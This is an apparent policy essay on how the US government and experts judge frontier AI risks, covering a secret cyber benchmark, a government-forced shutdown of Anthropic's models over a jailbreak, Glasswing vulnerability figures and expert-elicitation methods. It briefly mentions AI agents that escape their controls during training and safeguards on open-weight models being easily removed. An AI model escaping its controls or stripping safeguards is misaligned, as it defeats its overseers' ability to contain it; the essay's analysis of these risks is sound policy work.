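There is a good case for keeping a benchmark secret, because developers can't train their models to do well (or badly) on tests they haven't seen, and attackers learn less about which abilities worry the government. But a developer may then not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outside experts can't point out a badly chosen test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes.

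The federation proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. A separate standards agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined. The proposal would add some time and expense, but it would separate those who set the criteria from those who apply them. It would do less to widen the range of expertise, because the federation chose centres for their experience in AI and cybersecurity.

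### What was in place after August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. An official told CBS News that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary way of testing models' hacking abilities. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the government had still not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

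The same agencies can work more openly when they choose to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. The agencies published them in October, after members of an outside consortium commented. But the practices cover what to do after an incident, not which models are too dangerous to release.

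CAISI has the most relevant testing experience. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five developers, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Companies often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so its staff can see what the underlying model can do.

But CAISI is small and its independence is in doubt. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months in the job. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House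 had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could get it more attention and money.

### Who speaks for biology and health

The June order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not become a "covered frontier model". The order includes rural hospitals among the organisations that should get better access to defensive tools, but no health agency helps set the threshold.

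Health researchers may have some part in testing. CAISI runs a group through which experts from across the government can join its evaluations. When the Commerce Department founded the group in November 2024, its members included the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. But helping with an evaluation doesn't give the institutes a say in whether a model is released.

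Scientists advise at a higher level. The NSA's director has to consult the president's science adviser, and Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. In October he also created a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which has to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its scope includes biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists its four leaders, who run national intelligence, trade regulation, defence research and the government's personnel office. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is also reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the departments responsible.

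For now the federal government relies mainly on the companies to control biological risks, although it helped Anthropic develop an access programme for biologists. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to announce plans for their internal controls by the end of the year. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the plans must cover biological security as well as cybersecurity. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January. The companies will write the standards themselves, so a virologist or doctor who wants to influence the standards will have to persuade a developer.

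### What a single agency does well and badly

The clearest advantage of having a government agency decide is legal force, which outside assessors such as METR lack. On 12 June, after hours of persuasion had failed, the government sent a letter, and both models were offline in less than five hours. The government could also reject Anthropic's first repairs and keep the models offline until it was satisfied.

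An intelligence agency may also know things that nobody else does. If a foreign group had been using the jailbreak, the NSA would have been more likely to find out than Anthropic or Moussouris. But secret evidence is reliable only if the few people who can see it check it well. Even Anthropic had to work out from a verbal description which report had caused the order, and it couldn't correct mistakes in evidence it hadn't seen.

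Speed has a similar drawback. In an emergency it makes sense to stop a model first and investigate afterwards, because a few days without it will usually cost less than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. In June, though, most of the technical discussion with Anthropic came after the order, and it took more than two weeks. A rule for temporary suspensions could have required the government to show its evidence within days or restore access. (Anthropic, Amazon and others have since started to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.)

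Export controls were also the wrong tool. They restrict who may receive a technology, but a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. Under the letter's literal terms, a Canadian security engineer could not use Fable 5 to repair their employer's software, but an American criminal could still use the model. The letter achieved the government's aim only because Anthropic could not comply without cutting off every user.

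The officials in charge had little reason to weigh the benefits of the model. If an attacker had used Fable 5 against a bank, people would have asked why the officials had done nothing, but few would ever trace an unpatched flaw or an abandoned project to the shutdown. A source told Axios that the government involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue, but this didn't solve the problem because the agencies named deal mainly with security, technology and the economy. The lasting change the officials obtained was a classifier that blocks more harmless requests, though one case can't prove that such officials will always be too strict.

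### The case for one strong regulator

The events of June 2026 are a poor test of a strong regulator, because the United States didn't have one. The Commerce Department improvised with a law written for other purposes. That month, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on aviation safety. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and said it wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts.

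Such a regulator could correct much of what went wrong. Anthropic would have known the standard before it released Fable 5 and had a way to contest the evidence. OpenAI and Google would have had to meet the same standard, which would have eased the pressure to loosen thresholds. Responsibility would have been clearer than it was in June, when the president directed the decision, the Commerce Secretary signed it and several agencies approved the repairs.

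Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that favour it, and a large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose trusted partners could allow an administration to punish companies it disliked. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, which is a reason to set the rules by statute rather than through private letters.

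The comparison with aviation works less well for the hardest part of the regulator's job, which is deciding how much risk to accept. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents because engineers can use tests and the records of millions of flights to estimate how often they will happen. Nobody has a comparable record for epidemics that began with help from an AI model. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, unlike mechanical faults. And the people who benefit from AI, unlike airline passengers, don't bear most of its risk. An AI regulator would therefore have to make a more contentious value choice using weaker evidence.

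Even a strong regulator can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with CAISI's budget would be under more pressure to rely on developers, since they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists.

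More money would help, and so would the kind of openness found in car safety regulation, where the government crash-tests vehicles itself and publishes the data. But a well-funded regulator that hired mainly AI engineers and security officials would still lack laboratory and clinical experience. Congress could require the regulator to consult people who have that experience, but Congress would first have to work out which questions a virologist, a doctor or a network defender can answer better than the regulator's staff.

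## What scientists, clinicians, cyber-defenders and policymakers can each judge

A virologist can tell whether a model's answer would rescue a failing experiment, but that expertise doesn't make them a good judge of whether anyone would turn the experiment into a weapon, or of how many patients the local hospital could treat if someone did. Each profession also has its own stake in the decision, so its members' interests matter as well as their knowledge.

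### Biologists

Even with an AI model's help, an attacker would still have to get the materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, as Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Guerra, a molecular biologist by training, leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research institute. Biologists are the best judges of the laboratory steps. Because they train beginners, they know which steps a beginner can learn from written instructions and which take months of practice.

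They can also explain what a test result means. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and blocked most biology questions, it cited a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than AI systems built specifically for protein work. Anthropic saw this as promising for gene therapy, but also as a warning that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. It noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Virologists are the right people to judge how far predicting shell assembly is from designing a dangerous virus.

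Biologists lose most directly when a developer blocks their questions, and they can estimate the loss. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold, and that the work had produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. At launch, biologists outside the company had to use the older Opus 4.8 for most such work. A drug researcher would know how far to discount the tenfold figure, since it comes from the company selling the model, and that most promising candidates never become medicines. Even a much smaller speedup would add up across thousands of laboratories.

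Scientists' judgement is less dependable when a restriction would fall on their own publications. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology, some of which design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. They rated 13 as high concern and marked another 15 for case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Guerra worries more about openly available tools and data, including those from universities, than about those drug companies already keep private.

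Guerra proposes tiers of access that would restrict the most easily misused data to legitimate scientists. Researchers already accept similar controls on human genome data. But scientists build careers on open publication, and one who withholds a dataset will probably never learn whether doing so prevented an attack. Still, they have a selfish reason for caution. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, warned in The Irish Times that one "screw-up" would destroy whatever trust the public still has in science and medicine.

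### Biosafety, biosecurity and weapons specialists

A biologist who grows viruses for vaccines may know little about how DNA suppliers check their customers, and may never have studied a weapons programme. Other specialists work on these subjects, and a panel with three virologists could still lack most of what those specialists know.

Biosecurity specialists try to keep dangerous materials and knowledge away from people who would misuse them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra separates three dangers: AI could help someone acquire a weapon, get around the controls on materials, or design an agent that doesn't exist in nature. A laboratory biologist can say a good deal about making and designing agents, but judging whether a model would help someone get around the controls takes someone who knows those controls and their gaps. For example, DNA suppliers screen orders against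 lists of dangerous sequences. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. Scientists have already used AI models to design entirely new viruses, although these infect bacteria, not people.

Biosafety specialists deal with accidents, which are easy to overlook in a debate about terrorists. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman (GovAI, August 2026), starts from the long record of laboratory accidents in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so there would be more accidents even if each experiment were as safe as before. Some of the newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with no biosafety staff. Sudarshan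 and Hersman call them "gray zone" actors because they mean no harm, or have unclear intentions, but work at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them.

Vetting for trusted access that looks only for bad intentions would let through a sincere amateur who cannot contain a pathogen. GovAI therefore proposes requiring biosafety certification before people can use models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses, and standards for when automated laboratories should halt an experiment. Under its proposals, insurers, funders and investors would have to consider biosafety when deciding whom to support.

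GovAI says only that AI may raise the total risk of accidents. Nobody has the figures to show by how much, and one purpose of the registry is to collect them. Certification could also backfire, because it would exclude people without biosafety training, who could then turn to a model that anyone can download without a certificate. The proposal makes most sense as GovAI presents it, as a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks and not a replacement for them, because training and containment rules make unauthorised work easier to notice, whatever its purpose.

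Weapons experts know what attacks states and terrorists have attempted and why most failed. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, said that terrorists and lone attackers had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the agents are delicate and hard to use. It considered large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, even though the Soviet Union had run an enormous programme. A weapons expert would therefore point out to a virologist that being able to grow a pathogen is not enough to make a weapon.

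That history predates today's models, though, and part of this community's experience comes from nuclear arms. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe an April meeting where more than 100 experts discussed both nuclear and biological weapons. Lessons from one may not apply to the other. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) conclude that biological risks increasingly resemble a mixture of nuclear and cyber risks but remain distinct from both.

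Specialists in biosecurity and weapons also depend on the threat for grants and jobs. Their warnings may still be right, but they need evidence just as much as a company's claim that its product is safe.

### Clinicians, hospitals and public health agencies

The harm from a pathogen depends partly on how soon doctors and health agencies notice it and how many people they can treat. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus is a greater risk to a country that would take two months to spot an outbreak than to one that would take a week. Public health specialists can estimate that delay much better than an AI developer.

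They can also say what would shorten it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend nationwide wastewater testing and genetic sequencing that can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. A multi-year fund would pay for this and release extra money automatically in an emergency. The group also recommends a "warm start", in which the government and companies build the capacity to develop treatments and run clinical trials before an outbreak begins. These measures are partly meant to deter attackers, who have less to gain if health agencies can contain the disease quickly.

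Much of what hospitals have said publicly about frontier models concerns hacking. The HSCC Cybersecurity Working Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from an American health industry council, describes growing attacks on the sector, especially ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. Health organisations share warnings about threats through Health-ISAC. In its *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, chief security officer Errol Weiss fears fast, coordinated outages that disrupt patient care across a large area.

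Hospital technology chiefs have asked to take part in the response. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida argued in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that hospitals should work with AI developers alongside the big technology companies. Health care appeared to be missing from Project Glasswing's partners at the time.

The omission mattered because hospitals face constraints on patching that a software company may not know about. They can't easily shut down a clinical system for an update while patients depend on it. Much of their software comes from other companies, and some of it is so old that nobody will ever release a patch. Many hospitals also have thin or negative margins. Some have started to adapt. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia is arranging for same-day patching, and UNC Health in North Carolina has begun talking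 to clinical staff about maintenance at shorter notice.

In August the Coalition for Health AI (2026), a nonprofit that clinicians founded, announced a group of nearly 100 members to write guidance for hospitals on these threats. Most of the leaders it named are technology or security executives. Their experience suits that task, but practising clinicians would have to supply the evidence on what happens to a patient when a classifier blocks a doctor's question about a toxin or an infection. The clinicians' view would also be incomplete, because they see patients who suffer from a blocked answer but can't tell whom the block saved from an epidemic.

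Hospitals have financial interests too. Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* describes a letter in which the American Hospital Association asked the government to withdraw a proposed security rule. The rule would have required hospitals, among other things, to restore their systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack. The association called this infeasible and said it could increase risk. It may well be right, because a hospital that reconnects too early could let the attacker back in. But the association's members would also have had to pay to comply.

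### Cyber-defenders

Cyber-defenders can judge which flaws attackers could exploit today and how long repairs would take. Project Glasswing has produced unusually detailed figures on both. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners used the AI model Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners found hundreds each within a month. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

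Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of those serious flaws. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

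There were too few people to do the repairs. Businesses using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The expansion lets more defenders find flaws but doesn't add maintainers to fix them.

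The count of 75 patches probably makes the situation look worse than it was. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many still had most of that time left. Some also patch without announcing it. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data, objected that Anthropic would not release details, and rejected the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of disclosures from 22 May until about the start of September, which the need for secrecy doesn't obviously explain.

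After a maintainer writes a patch, every hospital, bank and agency that uses the software still has to install it. Waiting is dangerous because attackers can study the patch to work out which flaw it repairs. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, cites a Google report that hackers now use AI to do this. But a hurried patch can also break the system.

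This seems to have happened at the NSA on 17 November 2026. AI had helped to find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed. Outages also hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Apple within the same few days, and Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to think that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions. The public evidence doesn't go that far. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists the official explanations, and only the NSA's involves security patches. (Microsoft traced part of its outage to a defect in a network fix, but didn't say what the fix was for.)

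If patching can take part of the NSA offline, it can also take a hospital offline. A security engineer can estimate how often an update will fail, but needs a doctor or nurse to say what an hour offline would do to patients.

Many cyber-defenders work for companies that sell software or security products and can benefit commercially from a powerful model. Glasswing's participants include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Each needs the model for security, but would also gain from having a tool that smaller competitors lack. Such companies may be too willing to accept a restriction that exempts them.

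### Policymakers and intelligence officials

Biologists and security engineers can describe what an attacker could do, but they usually have little evidence about who wants to do it, which intelligence agencies collect. In spring 2026, members of the government's intelligence community gave leaders of the health industry's security group a classified briefing on the "Typhoon" hacking campaign, according to the HSCC Cybersecurity Working Group's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026). Hospital executives could hardly have gathered that information themselves. But academics sometimes find evidence of intent without secret sources. The Irish Times reported that a University of Cambridge study in July found Boko Haram militants using several companies' AI tools in combat operations and weapons engineering.

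Policymakers also know which legal powers exist and which a new measure would need. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laws that make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders, make developers test high-risk models for biological dangers before release, and extend safety rules to laboratories that run experiments remotely. They would offset the cost with tax credits and some protection from lawsuits. Only a legislature can impose such practices on companies that don't adopt them voluntarily.

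Officials often rely on exercises to prepare for events that haven't happened. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, and describe them in *Infinite Potential* (2026). In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Exercises like this can reveal that an agency lacks the authority or equipment it would need, but not how likely the scenario is, because the organisers choose it.

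Policymakers can also overlook how laboratories and hospitals work in practice. In May, RAND and the organisation Helena gathered 15 experts to turn proposed mitigations into plans that covered the resources and partners needed and the obstacles. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes their expertise as biosecurity policy, health security policy, AI policy, national security policy and foreign policy. Such a group is well suited to finding out which agency must sign a document, but it would need help to find out whether a laboratory or a hospital could do what the document required.

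It is elected officials' particular job to decide between groups that want different things. Biologists may want AI models to block fewer requests, while hospitals want more protection from hackers, and neither may want to pay. A legislature can decide, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result, though a citizens' assembly might be a more direct way to find out how much risk the public accepts.

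Officials can also lose their jobs over visible failures. TechRadar linked the removal of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to the November outages. Officials' priorities change with elections too. As attacks on health organisations grew in 2025, the new administration cut CISA's resources and ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, according to the health industry's working group.

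### Who controls RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against an AI-enabled biological attack, focusing on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The table groups the measures by purpose. Its last two columns are based on who runs the models, businesses and agencies involved.

| Purpose | What the measures include | Who would carry them out | Whose knowledge they need |
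|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access (three measures) | Safeguards for openly available models; trusted access to sensitive AI systems | AI developers, universities and others who publish biological tools | Biologists and biosecurity specialists |
| Screen orders (one) | Checks on products and customers, to keep weapon ingredients from attackers | DNA suppliers and other sellers, with legislators setting the rules | Biosecurity specialists and policymakers |
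| Detect misuse (two) | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models; sharing of warning signs | AI developers, suppliers and governments | AI engineers, biosecurity specialists and intelligence officials |
| Deter attacks (three) | Early warning of outbreaks, finding out who caused them, and rapid response | Health agencies, hospitals, police and intelligence agencies | Public health specialists, clinicians and intelligence officials |

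RAND wants all nine measures because different ones stop different attackers. A person working alone with little money may give up if they can't get information or materials. A state with a weapons programme can work around such barriers, and a developer's classifier does little against it. RAND thinks such a state is more likely to hold back if it expects other countries to identify it as the attacker or contain the outbreak. An AI company that consulted only its own engineers could easily spend heavily on stopping lone attackers and overlook states.

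Freely downloadable models further reduce the protection the classifier provides. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Their safeguards were also easy and cheap to remove. If that is right, a stricter classifier on Claude or ChatGPT adds less safety than it seems to, while better screening at DNA suppliers protects against users of every model.

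The detection measures depend most on cooperation. An attacker might try several AI models and place orders with several suppliers. Each company would see something ambiguous, and the pattern would appear only when someone combined what the companies saw, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains. RAND concludes that no single company, agency or nation can build the shared system this requires, and that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

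But this need for cooperation is an argument for sharing information, not for sharing decisions. A single agency could collect every warning sign and still decide alone what to do. Monitoring also has drawbacks that a security agency may underrate. For example, it would cover questions from doctors and patients, who have reasons to want privacy.

### Why cyber-defenders have better evidence

Cyber-defenders can check their judgements against decades of recorded break-ins, but biosecurity specialists have almost nothing comparable. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Several specialists pointed The Irish Times to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995, but the weapon in that attack was sarin, which is chemical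 rather than biological.

Testing is easier in cybersecurity too. A tester can let a model attack a simulated network, reset the network and try again. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Some of those experiments would be too dangerous to run, such as Guerra's example of testing whether AI could help someone build a new influenza virus. Researchers therefore test individual steps in the process and have to guess how they fit together.

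Outsiders can also correct a mistake about cybersecurity quickly. Before Fable 5's release, more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no universal jailbreak, but within days of the release Amazon's researchers found a narrower one. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an estimate that AI has doubled the chance of an engineered epidemic. The record of cyberattacks is an imperfect guide, because victims sometimes hide attacks and past attackers had no Mythos-class model, but new evidence keeps arriving.

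Biological attacks are so rare that experts can read the record in opposite ways. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University thinks the rarity of attacks suggests that people with the skill to carry one out don't necessarily want to. If so, giving more people that skill might do little harm.

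These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because AI could give the same skill to many more people. At that rate, American universities have awarded about 250,000 such doctorates since 2001. Suppose that one holder in 250,000 would attempt an attack (an invented figure). If AI gave the skill to ten million more people who were no more violent than the biologists, there would be 40 more attempts. At a tenth of that rate, there would still be four.

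A weapons expert could object that most of those biologists couldn't build a weapon if they tried. If so, their good record is little reassurance, because the difficulty of the work has protected everyone so far, and a model that removed that difficulty would be more dangerous. Intelligence officials know more about intent and laboratory scientists know more about difficulty, so neither group can settle the disagreement from its own evidence.

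Relman said in September that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. For now, anyone who sets a biological threshold has to rely on estimates from experts who disagree. These estimates can come from interviewing experts individually or from a Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds.

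## How expert judgements are collected and combined

When experts discuss a question until they agree on an estimate, senior or talkative people tend to dominate, others keep their doubts to themselves, and outsiders can't tell how the group arrived at its number. Structured expert elicitation instead follows a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the method's core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. The nuclear industry has long used structured elicitation where there have been too few accidents to estimate risks from past data.

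### A Delphi study step by step

Suppose a government wants to know how much a new AI model would increase the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals. The organisers first choose a panel of experts. They should write down who qualifies before inviting anyone, or they may choose people whose answers they expect to like.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT survey mentioned earlier, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers found them through their own database, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

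Next, the organisers write questions whose answers they could in principle check against events. For example, they could ask how many hospitals will turn away emergency patients for at least a day because of a cyberattack in the year after the model's release, and how many would do so if the company never released it. This is better than asking "Would this model significantly help attackers?", because two experts who agree about everything else may disagree about what "significantly" means.

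Even careful organisers find it hard to design a severity scale. Saeri and colleagues tested theirs on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The scale originally counted a financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but some AI risks already cost more than that each year, so the organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the upper limit of the next category down, "severe", at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

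Many virologists and security engineers have never had to express a belief as a probability, so some organisers train them first. An expert is well calibrated if the events they consider 10% likely happen about one time in ten. In a typical exercise, experts answer factual questions by giving ranges they are 90% sure of, then check how many ranges contain the correct answer. Most find that their ranges are too narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, combines such exercises with advice on forecasting.

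The experts then make their estimates privately and give reasons, which can show that two people understood a question differently. In the 272-person study, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore consider minor harm the most likely outcome and still give a catastrophe a 5% chance.

The organisers send everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. The experts may then revise their estimates. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, the questionnaire was pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

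The organisers should also define consensus before the first round. Otherwise they can choose a definition afterwards that produces the agreement they wanted. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They counted the answers as consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it. They set no such rule for the probabilities of harm, because forcing each expert into a single category would have hidden their uncertainty.

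### What the 272 experts estimated

One of the 24 risks in the study covered weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new mitigations for AI. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" mitigations, the average fell to 12%. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more without new mitigations, and five above 10% with them.

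These numbers are alarming but of little use to someone configuring a classifier. The weapons category includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so two experts could both answer 21% while thinking of different events. The organisers also described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different package. The drop from 21% to 12% shows that the panel expects mitigations to help, but not which ones.

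Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but people often study a danger because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their panel of AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. The study is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for estimating any one of them. Even the comparisons have limits, because it is easier to picture a weapon causing a million deaths than a gradual loss of democratic rights doing so.

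### How IDEA and Cooke's method differ from Delphi

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to one another, which a classic Delphi study does not. They first make private estimates, then discuss their differences as a group, and then make new private estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that written comments would leave unresolved. It also gives more influence to persuasive people, but the final estimates are private, so nobody has to agree with those people in public.

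Experts using IDEA also give four numbers each time: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. An expert might put the chance that an attack succeeds between 2% and 15%, with a best guess of 6%, and be 80% sure of the range. Experts choose their own confidence level instead of all having to give a 90% range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

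Organisers of Delphi and IDEA studies usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's performance weighting, which *Scalable Delphi* dates to 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of "seed" questions from the same field, mixed in with the study's other questions, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

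Those three values divide the possible answers to each question into four bands. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest. An expert who matches that pattern exactly gets a calibration score of 1 under Cooke's method. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might find five true answers in each band, and would score about 0.0001.

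An information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving uselessly wide ones. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so the overconfident expert in this example would have almost no influence, however eminent they were.

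Seed questions that resemble the real one are hard to find. In cybersecurity, organisers could ask experts, before the answer became public, what share of the serious flaws an AI model reported were real. In biology, they could have asked experts to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before its publication in February 2026. But while a good prediction would have shown that an expert understands how beginners learn laboratory work, it would have been weak evidence that they can judge what terrorists will attempt. Cooke's method could then give the most weight to someone with the wrong expertise.

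### Why the combining rule matters

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The simple average is 3.7%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The organisers convert each estimate into odds, multiply the three together, take the cube root and convert the result back into a probability, which is about 1.0%.

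If the disaster would kill a million people, the simple average implies 37,000 expected deaths a year and the other rule about 10,000. If an agency required stronger safeguards above 2%, the rule alone would decide whether the model needed them. The two rules also respond differently when one expert changes their mind:

| The three estimates | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
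| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

One very high estimate can raise the simple average a lot, while a very low one hardly affects it. With the geometric mean, a single near-zero estimate can greatly lower the panel's combined result, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero.

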